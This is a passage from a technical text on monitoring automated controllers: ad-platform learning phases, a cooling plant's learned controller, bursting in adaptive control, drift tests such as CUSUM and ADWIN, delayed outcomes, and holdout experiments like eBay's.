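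Meta's *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info*, a reference page for programmers, lists three statuses: learning, success and fail. "Fail" means that the ad set is not producing enough results to leave the learning phase. A small business selling expensive goods could have this status and still make a profit. "Success" means that the ad set has left the learning phase. This can happen in its first week, when many results from that week's clicks are still to come, because Meta by default credits an advertisement with actions up to 28 days after a click.

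Merging ad sets can solve a shortage of data. If four ad sets each get three events a day, each has only 21 after a week, short of the 50 it needs. One ad set with all 12 events a day reaches 50 in just over four days. Meta recommends merging when the audiences are similar, though the advertiser then learns less about how they differ.

Meta may also change the threshold. In *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events?*, Jon Loomer, who writes about Meta's advertising tools, reports that his learning phase required only ten events in three days for some weeks, then went back to 50 in seven days without explanation. He suspects a test, because Meta's documentation had kept the higher figure. Meta now also lists a "dynamic" learning phase with its own thresholds for conversions and days. A lower threshold removes the label sooner but does not reduce the uncertainty, which is still 62 per cent at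 ten events.

### How edits prolong the learning period

Meta counts an ad set's conversions from its last significant edit. An ad set with ten conversions a day reaches 50 after five days, but if its owner makes a significant edit every four days, the count never passes 40. Meta therefore advises advertisers to make several changes at once, so that they share one learning period. In this example, three changes would take five days if made together and 15 if made one after another. Meta acknowledges that an advertiser who combines changes may not be able to tell which one affected the results.

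On Google, an advertiser with a seven-day delay who changes a setting every two weeks never completes three cycles. Random variation in sales encourages such changes. With an average of 35 sales a week, the weekly total will range from about 23 to 47 by chance. An advertiser who changes the target after a week with 25 sales, and changes it back after a week with 44, may be responding only to chance. Each change starts another period of adjustment.

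How much an edit disrupts learning is less clear. Jon Loomer notes that Meta does not define how large a budget change must be to count as significant. Its example, an increase from $100 to $101, only shows that a trivial change is unlikely to matter. Smartly, which sells software for managing advertisements on Meta, argues that Meta also stores what it has learned at the campaign and account levels, so an edit to an advertisement loses only part of it. This is plausible, and Google likewise reports that data from earlier campaigns shortens the learning period. But Smartly has a commercial interest in this claim, because its product adjusts budgets automatically, which can trigger the learning phase. When Meta restarts its count, the advertiser knows that Meta needs new evidence, but not how much of the old evidence Meta still uses.

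### Exploration and scarce data in the cooling plant

The cooling controller had to generate much of its own training data. It spent 5 per cent of its steps exploring, which came to about 14 steps, or 72 minutes, between daily retrainings. In those steps, it chose at random from the permitted settings, with probability proportional to e^(βs). The score s rises with lower predicted energy use and with greater disagreement among the networks, and β sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. The controller therefore mostly explored settings that looked promising but uncertain.

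Fourteen exploratory steps a day are few for a controller with 12 settings. During the live experiments, the learned controller and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days, so there were only about 215 exploratory steps a month. Even counting every step, three weeks of operation produced only about 6,000 sets of readings, all limited to the weather in those weeks.

The engineers had less than a year of records from the old rules. The control settings never changed in those records, so early models had learned to ignore them. Ten more years of the same records would not have solved the problem, because they would still have contained no evidence of what happens when a setting changes.

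Luo and colleagues first cut the model's inputs from 176 available sensor readings to a more carefully chosen 50, and gave different parts of the network different inputs. The model then responded to most of the settings as expected, but it still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. They then trained it only on data from the learned controller's own operation. They discarded about ten times as much data from the old rules because they suspected that strong correlations in that data had hidden the pumps' effect. They did not have time to test each fix separately, so it is uncertain how much this one helped.

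At one site, the controller's cumulative energy savings rose during the experiment. More data may have improved the model, but the engineers also fixed software during that time, and the autumn weather may have left more room for savings. Early gains or losses are therefore weak evidence of whether a controller is learning well or has failed.

### Persistent excitation and bursting

Control engineers had met the same difficulty decades earlier in adaptive controllers, which estimate the properties of a process while controlling it. Such a controller needs persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough, and in enough different combinations, to reveal each property separately. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, starts from the model

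y = wᵀθ* + d,

where y is the measured output, w is a list of input signals, θ* is the list of their true effects and d is an unknown disturbance. The inputs are persistently exciting if there are a time T and a positive number δ such that, for every window from t to t + T,

∫ w(τ)w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δI,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, every weighted combination of the inputs must differ noticeably from zero at some point in each window.

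Two settings that always move together fail this condition, because their difference is always zero. Suppose raising the first by one unit adds 3 kW to a plant's power use and raising the second adds 1 kW. If they always rise together, the data contain only the combined effect of 4 kW, and a model with effects of −1 and 5 fits just as well. That model predicts that raising the first setting by one and lowering the second by one would save 6 kW, when it would actually add 2 kW. A controller that searches for savings is likely to pick this kind of change, because the model's error makes the change look good.

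An adaptive controller can get into this state even if it starts with a good model. While the process runs steadily, small disturbances can gradually move the estimates from 3 and 1 to −1 and 5 without noticeable prediction error. When the controller eventually acts on the wrong estimates, large errors appear. The resulting variation provides the data needed to correct the model, the process settles down, and the estimates can start to drift again. Engineers call these outbreaks of error bursting. Brian Anderson showed in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) that bursts can occur with several widely known estimation algorithms, and he suggested adding input signals that vary at many frequencies.

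A reviewer of Anderson's paper objected that algorithms from a 1981 book avoid the problem. Tsakalis argued that the problem comes from what the estimator tries to minimise, not from the form of the algorithm, and proved that bursts can occur in a wide class of algorithms. An example with one unknown number shows how the proof works. Suppose the input's true effect on the output is 1, the estimator cannot rule out an effect of 11, and disturbances never exceed 0.01. While the input is 0.001, a disturbance of 0.01 makes the output 0.011, which is what an effect of 11 would produce with no disturbance. The estimate therefore moves to 11. If the input then jumps to 1, the prediction is wrong by about 10.

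Smaller disturbances do not remove the danger. If they are a hundred times smaller, an input a hundred times smaller produces the same wrong estimate. As disturbances shrink towards zero, the size of the worst possible burst approaches a limit that depends only on the largest input and the range of effects the estimator allows.

The true effects can also change while the inputs are nearly constant. Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" to such a change until the inputs vary again, when the whole error appears at once. A dead zone, in which the estimator ignores errors below a set size, is one partial remedy. It can suppress bursts when the true effects are fixed, but there is no comparable guarantee when they change slowly.

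These worst-case proofs about linear models do not show how often a neural network that sets bids or runs chillers will fail. But they explain why an operator should be careful about switching off exploration once results look settled. Good control keeps a process steady, which leaves little evidence about whether the model is still right. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson counted bursting among the failures that had given practitioners good reason to distrust adaptive control.

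### Telling noise from failure

Before starting or changing a controller, the operator can set a waiting time, a limit on losses and a rule for stopping. The wait has to be long enough for a useful number of results to arrive. For the advertiser with five sales a day and a seven-day delay, waiting 21 days gives complete results for the first two weeks of clicks. If the controller does as well as the old method, those clicks should lead to about 70 sales, though chance variation means the total would usually fall anywhere between 54 and 86.

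The advertiser could therefore decide to stop if the total is below 54. A controller as good as the old method would trigger this rule only about 2 per cent of the time. The rule would almost always catch a halving of sales. It would catch a 30 per cent loss about three times in four, but a 15 per cent loss only about once in five. Detecting smaller losses reliably requires a larger, controlled comparison.

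Setting the rule in advance matters because an operator who watches every day's results will see some that look alarming. If sales average five a day, about 4 per cent of days will have no more than one sale. Over 21 days, the chance of at least one such day is 58 per cent. An operator who stopped a controller after any such day would stop more than half of those that were working normally.

A loss limit covers failures that are too expensive to leave until the planned review, and it has to allow for results that have not arrived. At $40 a sale, the advertiser spends $200 a day, or $1,400 before the first sale can arrive. From then on, the results of the latest $1,400 worth of clicks are always unknown. If the advertiser is willing to lose at most $3,000, it should stop once its confirmed losses reach $1,600, since those clicks might bring no sales. If the controller sold nothing, the advertiser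 would stop on day 15, six days before the review. Google also accepts temporary bid limits when results are unusually volatile, but recommends removing them once performance is stable.

A week of higher energy use may be acceptable while the controller learns, but some limits, such as those that keep a clinic from overheating, should apply immediately. In the cooling experiments, the old rules took over automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or could not find a permitted action. The engineers and Trane could also switch the controller off at any time, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

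If the operator edits the controller during the trial, the waiting time has to start again, because the earlier results came from a different setup. Losses should still count toward the limit from the original start. Otherwise, a series of well-meant edits could keep a failing controller running indefinitely.

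## Drift in the proxy and statistical tests for it

A controller that did well in its first review can still get worse later. The relation between its proxy and the true outcome may change, and so may the data behind the proxy. Both are drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use the term "concept drift" mainly for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Since

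P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

this wider definition also covers a change in how often each input occurs, even if each input leads to the same outcomes as before. An operator can see a change in P(X) at once, and it often does no harm. A change in P(Y | X) may remain invisible until outcomes arrive.

### Four causes of drift

A statistical alarm shows that something has probably changed, but not why, and the right repair depends on the cause.

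Drift in the proxy may be caused by a faulty sensor or faulty tracking. In the cooling plant, the mismatch between the chillers' thermometers and the one in the shared pipe changed over time. Luo and colleagues found that the thermometers slowly drifted from their original calibration, and that the readings jumped when engineers recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

Repairing a sensor can disrupt a learned controller. Suppose the chiller's sensor was faulty when the cooling controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F. Once engineers correct the sensor, the same setting produces water at 47°F, which is 2°F above the limit. The controller retrained daily on all its accumulated data, so after a month of operation, the first day of corrected readings would make up only about 3 per cent of the total. Engineers should therefore treat a sensor repair as a change to the controller.

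Simple checks can find many faults of this kind. Luo and colleagues found sensors stuck at one value, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units did not match those in the constraints. They turned the problems at the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker. A similar fault occurs in advertising when a shop redesigns its website and leaves the tracking code off the confirmation page, so recorded conversions stop while sales continue.

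A change in the population can look like a fault. Suppose 8 per cent of a shop's returning visitors buy something, compared with 2 per cent of new visitors. If the share of new visitors rises from a half to three-quarters, the overall rate falls from 5 to 3.5 per cent, although neither group has changed its behaviour. A bidder that estimates each group's rate correctly needs no adjustment.

When the relation itself changes, the same inputs start to produce different results. Over months or years, mineral scale, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers, so the same settings use more energy at the same load. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once, and a model that has adapted to the dirty equipment then overestimates energy use.

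The relation between the proxy and the true outcome can also change without affecting the proxy. Suppose a shop's advertisements caused 60 of the 100 conversions attributed to them last year. The shop has since become well known, so more of the buyers would have come anyway, and the advertisements now cause only 30 of the 100. No test on the number of conversions can detect this loss, so the shop would have to measure the true outcome by experiment.

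Finally, the controller may itself cause the drift. A bidder that raises its bids on phones brings in more phone users, which changes the population it learns from. The cooling controller chose settings that the old rules had never used, so a model that predicted well under them could predict badly under the new controller. Retraining on data the controller has shaped can correct such errors or reinforce them.

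Operators also cause changes. During the live cooling experiment, engineers repeatedly revised the software that passed the controller's choices to the equipment. Operators who keep a dated list of such changes can check it first when an alarm occurs.

### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest control chart, called a three-sigma or Shewhart chart, plots each reading and raises an alarm when one lies more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. It tests each reading separately, so it can miss a small shift that lasts for weeks. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up the evidence from successive readings.

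To detect a rise, the operator first converts each reading x into a number of standard deviations from the normal mean, y = (x − μ)/σ. The running sum C starts at zero, and each new reading updates it:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k).

The test subtracts a fixed allowance k from every reading and raises an alarm when the sum C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, which uses −y in place of y, detects falls.

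While nothing has changed, the allowance lowers the sum by k per reading on average. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of low readings does not delay a later alarm. After a rise of δ standard deviations, the sum grows by δ − k per reading on average. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting k = δ/2 gives the fastest average detection of a shift of size δ among charts with the same false alarm rate. A test for a shift of one standard deviation therefore uses k = 0.5, often with h = 5.

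A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through an example using simulated readings with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the mean is about 56.5.

| Reading | Value | Standardised value y | y − 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
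| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

The sum passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth reading after the shift. A three-sigma chart would not have raised an alarm, because none of the 15 readings went above 65.

The running sum also gives an estimate of the new mean, here 55.2. This is too low because the sum had been above zero since the second reading, so the estimate includes six readings from before the shift. For the same reason, an operator who dates the change from when the sum left zero would place it too early.

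The average run length is the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. For a three-sigma chart, it is one divided by the chance that a single reading falls outside the limits. If the readings are normally distributed, that chance is 0.27 per cent with no shift, which gives an average run length of 370. After a shift of one standard deviation, the chance rises to 2.28 per cent and the average run length falls to 44. The chapter compares these figures with those for a CUSUM that uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

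| Shift in standard deviations | Average run length, three-sigma chart | Average run length, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so many operators run both. After a repair, an operator can start the running sum at h/2 instead of zero to detect a failed repair sooner. This head start cuts the average run length to 6.4 readings for a shift of one standard deviation, and only from 465 to 430 readings when there is no shift.

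These figures apply to independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation. Temperatures in a building follow a daily cycle and sales often follow a weekly one, so charts of the raw numbers would give many more false alarms. The operator should instead chart the difference between each reading and the value expected for that hour, weekday or weather.

The operator must also decide how often to add a point. A CUSUM chart updated at every five-minute control step would give a false alarm about every 39 hours, while a single chart updated daily would give one about every 15 months. But if the cooling engineers kept a separate daily chart for each of their 24 constrained sensor readings, they could expect a false alarm on one of the charts about every 19 days.

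### Adaptive windows

CUSUM requires a known normal mean. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, instead estimates the current mean from recent data. It keeps a window of recent results, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As results arrive, it compares the averages of the older and newer parts of the window at many dividing points. If the averages differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the oldest results until no such difference remains. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

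In the basic version, the threshold is

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / 2m], with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the older and newer parts, and n is their total. Here δ is not the size of a shift but an upper limit on the chance of a false cut at any one step.

If each result records whether a user was satisfied, δ is 0.05 and each part holds 1,000 results, the threshold is about 0.11. A fall in satisfaction from 80 to 65 per cent would shorten the window, but a fall to 75 per cent would not. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 5,500 results in each part. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a version that uses the observed variance and can detect smaller changes when the results vary little.

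ADWIN's limit on false cuts holds only if the results are independent and stay within a fixed range, so a regular difference between weekdays and weekends can trigger cuts when nothing is wrong. ADWIN compares recent results with slightly older ones rather than with a fixed standard. Once it has dropped the older results, a lower level of satisfaction becomes the baseline. The operator should record every cut and keep a reference sample from a period known to be good.

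### Detection when outcomes arrive late

Run lengths count results, but an operator loses money by the day. If a chart gains one point a day and each point is complete only after the outcome delay, then

average time to detection in days = outcome delay + average run length.

Suppose an advertiser makes 100 sales a day, each recorded seven days after the click. If the sales are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10, so a 10 per cent fall is a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM detects it after an average of 7 + 10.4 = 17.4 days, and a three-sigma chart after 7 + 43.9 = 50.9 days. For a 20 per cent fall, the averages are 11 days for the CUSUM and 13.3 for the chart, or 34 and 36.3 if sales take 30 days to be recorded. For the larger fall, switching to the CUSUM therefore saves only 2.3 days, while cutting the recording delay from 30 days to seven saves 23.

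For a small advertiser with five sales a day, the lower three-sigma limit is below zero, so the chart can never signal a fall. Weekly totals average 35, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a 17 per cent fall is a shift of one standard deviation. The CUSUM takes an average of 10.4 weekly totals to detect a shift of that size, or more than 11 weeks with the seven-day delay.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* points out that most methods in drift research ignore this delay. They assume that the label, the true result for each prediction, arrives with the inputs, which rarely happens in working systems. *DT-GOL* (2026) gives an example in which drift occurs at step 5,000 and labels arrive 500 steps late. Until step 5,500, every label that arrives describes the old conditions, so a test based on labels cannot detect the drift. A model that keeps learning during this interval, which *DT-GOL*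 calls the "blind adaptation zone", adapts to conditions that no longer exist. For the advertiser with 100 sales a day, the interval lasts seven days.

If outcomes take longer to arrive than the change lasts, an alarm based on them comes too late to help. For example, a weekend sale is over before a shop with a 30-day delay sees the results. *When Does Oversampling Help?* describes the effect of the ratio between delay and drift as an open question, at least for data in which some outcomes are rare.

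Labels that arrive at different times also distort the measured accuracy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with eight predictions, one of which never receives a label. Six of the eight are correct, an accuracy of 75 per cent. By time 5, three labels have arrived and two of the labelled predictions are correct, so the measured accuracy is 67 per cent. By time 7, five labels have arrived and four of the labelled predictions are correct, which raises it to 80 per cent. An operator can reduce this error by comparing groups of actions that have had the same amount of time to produce results.

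### What can be tested before outcomes arrive

While waiting, the operator can test the controller's inputs, its predictions, and any early results. A bidder's operator might chart the share of searches from phones or the average predicted chance of a sale. Another method, STUDD, pairs a model with a second one, as teacher and student, and treats growing disagreement between their predictions as a sign of drift.

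Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a test for very large datasets at American Express, where true results are not available immediately. It applies statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM, to data without labels. In their experiments, it detected drift more reliably than earlier methods under the same computing limits. They also adapted it to detect further drift after the operator has found a first.

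Tests that use only inputs and predictions cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) that leaves both the same. If a competitor cuts its prices, the same people may make the same searches and the bidder may predict the same sales, but fewer people buy, and the first evidence of the change is in the sales data.

Early results can provide some of that evidence sooner. Suppose a quarter of the 100 daily sales in the earlier example arrive within one day of the click, and the rest by day seven. The early count averages 25, with a standard deviation of 5. A 40 per cent fall shifts the early count by two standard deviations and the full count by four. A CUSUM detects this fall after about 5 days using the early count and 9 using the full count. Detecting a 10 per cent fall takes 39 days with the early count and 17 with the full count, because the smaller count is noisier relative to its size. Both charts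 are therefore worth running.

Using early results as a proxy for total sales also relies on a stable delay before customers buy. If customers start taking longer to decide, the early count falls even if total sales stay the same. Google offers advertisers a forecast of conversions still to come, which should have the same weakness because it is based on their typical delay.

Input drift that triggers an alarm is often harmless. In the cooling trials, the learned controller saved less energy in hot weather with a high load, probably because equipment near its maximum capacity leaves few options. It still used less energy than the old rules did. An operator who stopped it whenever the weather moved outside its usual range would have lost those savings.

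Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more common. With a million searches a day, a rise in the phone share from 60.0 to 60.3 per cent is more than four standard errors, though it would hardly affect any bid. The operator should therefore set the alarm to go off only when a difference is both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on automated risk decisions, argues that research on drift detection leaves out whether the evidence behind a decision is still sufficient after a drift. This question is useful after an input alarm. The cooling trial ran from July to November and covered a wide range of weather, so a warm week in September would be no reason to doubt its results. A severe cold spell in January might be a reason, because the plant may then cool its water without running the compressors,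 and the trial may offer little evidence about that.

### Faults that the controller hides

A controller that compensates for a fault can keep the measured result normal. Suppose a bidder pays $2 a click, 5 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, and the target is $40 per sale. A tracking fault then stops recording half the sales. The measured conversion rate falls to 2.5 per cent, and the bidder cuts its bid to $1, which soon brings the measured cost per sale back to $40. The advertiser is now bidding half as much as it should and losing customers. The fault would show clearly in a chart of the bids, but not in a chart of the measured cost per sale once that cost had returned to normal.

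A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, which process engineers call masking. Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, explains this with integral control, a common method in which the controller's adjustment is proportional to the sum of all past errors. The adjustment keeps changing until the average error is close to zero, so a chart of the output has only a short "window of opportunity" to detect the fault.

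Suppose a fault raises the output by two standard deviations and the controller removes half of the remaining error after each reading. Ignoring random noise, the errors are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 rises to 1.5 and then 2 before it starts to fall, so it never reaches its threshold of 5. Without the controller, the same fault would trigger an alarm at the fourth reading. The controller's adjustment, however, moves two standard deviations from its normal value and stays there for as long as the fault lasts.

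The variation that the controller removes from the output reappears in its actions. If d is the disturbance, the best controller sets its action x to minus its forecast of d. The error left in the output, e, is then the forecast error, which is uncorrelated with the forecast. It follows that

Var(d) = Var(x) + Var(e).

The better a controller works, the more of the evidence about disturbances is found in its actions. In 1991, the chemical engineer John MacGregor suggested that operators chart these actions.

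MacGregor argued in 1988 for using control charts on automatically controlled processes. Control engineers, who adjusted processes, had until then worked largely apart from quality statisticians, who looked for causes they could remove. He compared automatic adjustments to "bandaids" that hide problems in the process itself. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, discussed common misunderstandings about the two roles and showed with simple examples that the best control scheme depends on the type of disturbance, the process and the costs.

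Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, combined feedback control with CUSUM monitoring at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin. Their controller adjusted the catalyst in each batch to keep the resin's viscosity on target. They calculated that a lasting shift in the process would affect the first batch in full, but that the controller would then reduce the effect to about a quarter. A CUSUM tuned to detect a shift of 2.8 units in measured viscosity was therefore tuned to an underlying shift of 10.9 units. They deliberately left out integral control, which would have removed the remaining quarter and with it the lasting evidence of the shift.

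The CUSUM alarms led the plant's staff to a faulty catalyst valve and to limits on heat transfer during the reaction. They reprogrammed the temperature control and began work on the heat exchangers. The standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35 per cent after the plant introduced the controller and the chart, though other engineering work went on at the same time.

Vander Wiel and colleagues charted only the output, because they knew the control rule exactly and could work out the controller's actions from the output. The operator of an opaque controller cannot work out the actions this way, so has more reason to chart both the output and the actions.

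Simulations by Tsung support charting both the controller's actions and its output. He added a shift of two standard deviations to four kinds of disturbance and ran each case 10,000 times. In one case, the action chart took an average of 7.6 readings to detect the shift and the output chart took 40.9. In another, the action chart took 56.2 and the output chart took 2.9. Even in a case where the output chart was faster on average, at 4.6 readings against 10.3, in one run it missed the shift for 50 readings while the action chart detected it at the sixteenth. Two charts give more false alarms than one, so their limits need to be slightly wider.

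The cooling controller masked a sensor fault by correcting for it. It held the shared sensor's reading at its limit, so a chart of the shared temperature would have shown nothing unusual. The fault would have appeared as a lasting gap of 2°F between the chiller's setting and the shared temperature, which an operator could chart whenever one chiller runs alone. Luo and colleagues present the correction as one of the controller's improvements, and it may well have saved energy, but the gap alone does not show which of the two sensors is wrong. The engineers would need a third thermometer to find out.

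A learned controller changes its settings for good reasons, such as the weather, so a chart of the raw settings would be hard to read. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the controller's choices with those of the old rules, and the gap between the two is more useful to chart. If the gap changes and stays changed in similar weather and at similar load, the controller may have found a better strategy or may be compensating for a fault. An engineer should then inspect the equipment, even if energy use and temperatures look normal.

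## Experiments that measure the true outcome

Drift tests use data that the operator already has, which cannot show what would have happened without the controller. For example, a shop that wants to know how many sales its advertisements caused has to withhold the advertisements from some people and see how many of them buy anyway.

To measure how many sales its advertisements cause, a shop must choose at random who is shown them and who is not. A bidder that maximises attributed conversions targets likely buyers, because a sale counts the same whether the advertisement persuaded the customer or the customer had already decided to buy. If the shop compared people who saw its advertisements with people who did not, it would be comparing likely buyers with unlikely ones. The better the bidder was at finding likely buyers, the more effective the advertisements would seem. Random assignment makes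 the two groups alike on average before the experiment starts, and the bidder cannot influence who is in which.

The experiment also needs a measure that the controller does not optimise. Even a careful second count of attributed conversions would include people who would have bought anyway.

### Holdouts

Suppose a shop's advertisements could reach 200,000 people. The shop splits these people at random into two equal groups and shows no advertisements to one, the holdout. Over a month, the holdout makes 1,000 purchases and the other group makes 1,100. The advertisements therefore caused about 100 purchases, although the attribution report may count 300.

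Both totals include every purchase, whether the buyer arrived through an advertisement, an unpaid search result or a bookmark. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that errors in attributing purchases to channels therefore cannot affect the result.

Chance can still affect the difference of 100 purchases between the two counts. That difference has a standard deviation of √(1,000 + 1,100), or about 46, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 190 purchases. The shop cannot yet tell whether its advertisements pay for themselves, but it can rule out the 300 purchases in the attribution report. An experiment can therefore expose a badly inflated proxy even when it is too small to measure the true effect precisely.

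### The eBay experiments

The best-known example comes from eBay, which in 2012 was paying search engines to show its advertisements beside their results. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay.

In one experiment, eBay stopped paying two smaller search engines for advertisements on searches that included the word "eBay", but kept paying Google for them as a comparison. Almost all the people who would have clicked the advertisement clicked the unpaid link to eBay instead. Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from these advertisements.

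eBay turned off its advertisements for other searches, such as those for a particular product, in roughly 30 per cent of US regional markets. It compared the change in sales there with the change in markets where the advertisements continued. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between regions and of changes that affect the whole country, such as a holiday. Sales in the markets without advertisements hardly fell.

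A conventional statistical analysis of eBay's records, with adjustments for region and date, implied a return on advertising of more than 1,600 per cent. The return measured in the experiment was −63 per cent, so each dollar spent brought back about 37 cents. The conventional estimate was so high because people who intend to buy something also search for it and click on advertisements. More data of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

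The advertisements led new and infrequent customers to buy more, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought anyway. A little-known shop has few regular customers and might well get a better return than eBay did. The experiments measured short-term sales, so they provide little evidence of whether years without advertising would make people forget eBay.

### Attributed and caused conversions since then

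Later experiments confirm that attribution usually overstates the effect of advertising, but the size of the error varies widely. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan et al., 2026) describes 18 rounds of experiments at TikTok, which advertises to attract new users. In the two markets with detailed published results, advertising was credited with 2.8 to 4.3 times as many new users as it caused, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the credited users would have joined without it.

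*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) reports a much smaller error. It uses large US advertising experiments run on Meta's platforms in late 2019 and early 2020, and covers 2,226 combinations of an experiment and a measured result, such as purchases or page views. On average, the number of conversions within seven days of a last click was 1.33 times the number that the advertisements caused. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, suggest that clicks may be more informative there than on a search engine because people open a social network to browse, so someone who stops to click on an advertisement and then buys has probably responded to it.

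The average error was a third, but dividing every figure by 1.33 would not reliably correct the figures for individual campaigns. The error differed so much between campaigns that the raw figures explained only 19 per cent of the variation in conversions caused per dollar. They were much better at ranking campaigns, with a rank correlation of 0.89. An advertiser could therefore use them to decide which of two campaigns to cut first, but not whether either was worth its cost. On the second question, the raw figures led to a different decision from the experiment in 12 to 20 per cent of campaigns.

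Gordon and colleagues then trained a model to predict each experiment's result from the campaign's features, including its last-click conversions. The model explained 88 per cent of the variation in results for campaigns it had not seen. This figure fell to 72 per cent for advertisers absent from the training data, and it fell by about 21 percentage points when the model predicted results for a different year. An operator can therefore use a limited number of experiments to correct the proxy for many other campaigns, but the correction goes out of date.

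TikTok uses a similar correction. In the published results, its corrected figures ranged from 7 per cent below the experimental figures to 10 per cent above them. The corrected figures now guide the company's budgets, so they are a new proxy and may also drift from the true outcome. Li and colleagues guard against this by testing each version of the correction only on experiments more recent than its training data. After TikTok began using the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. The correction may not account for the whole fall, since the company reports no comparison with markets that kept the old figures.

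### How many conversions an experiment needs

Most advertisers are much smaller than eBay or TikTok, and many cannot run a useful experiment. The size an experiment needs depends on the smallest change worth detecting and on the power of the test, which is the chance that it will detect such a change if there is one.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and each would have n conversions if the change had no effect. Each count has a standard deviation of about √n, so their difference has one of √(2n). A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate needs a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. For 80 per cent of experiments to pass that mark, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all. If the change raises or lowers conversions by a proportion δ, the true difference is δn. Then

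δn = 2.80 × √(2n), which gives n = 15.7/δ².

Detecting a 10 per cent change requires about 1,570 conversions in each group, or about 1,650 if the change is an increase, because the larger count is also slightly noisier. Roughly 1,600 per group is therefore a reasonable minimum.

| Change to detect | Conversions per group | Days needed at 100 conversions a day | Days needed at 5 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
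| 20% | 390 | 8 | 157 |
| 10% | 1,570 | 31 | 627 |
| 5% | 6,270 | 125 | 2,509 |
| 2% | 39,200 | 784 | 15,680 |

The outcome delay adds to these times. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as long, so an advertiser with five sales a day can realistically look only for large effects. The formula also assumes that sales are independent. The experiment needs more sales if the same customers buy repeatedly or if it assigns whole regions instead of individuals.

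Holdouts need especially large samples because they count all purchases, including the many that the advertisements did not cause. If advertisements raise a group's total purchases by 5 per cent, the experiment needs about 6,270 purchases in each group to detect the increase, even if the attribution report credits the advertisements with far more purchases than they caused. The median experiment in the data from Meta had 7.4 million users.

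An operator can also choose how many people to hold out. In those experiments, the median holdout was 10 per cent of users. With this split, detecting a 10 per cent change takes about 870 conversions in the holdout and 7,840 in the other group. At 100 conversions a day, that takes 87 days, compared with 31 for an even split. But the advertiser withholds its advertisements from only a little over half as many potential buyers, so the smaller holdout makes sense if the advertisements work and the decision can wait.

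### Alternating controllers in the cooling plant

Luo and colleagues compared a learned cooling controller with the old rules. One chiller plant supplies the whole building through shared pipes, so they could not run both controllers at once. Instead, they alternated the two daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on a similar number of Mondays, Tuesdays and so on.

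Water that one controller has cooled is still in the pipes when the other takes over. To keep such effects out of the results, Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and by building load, the amount of heat the plant has to remove. They compared the controllers only across hours in the same temperature band and the same load band, then averaged the differences, weighting each combination of bands by the time spent in it.

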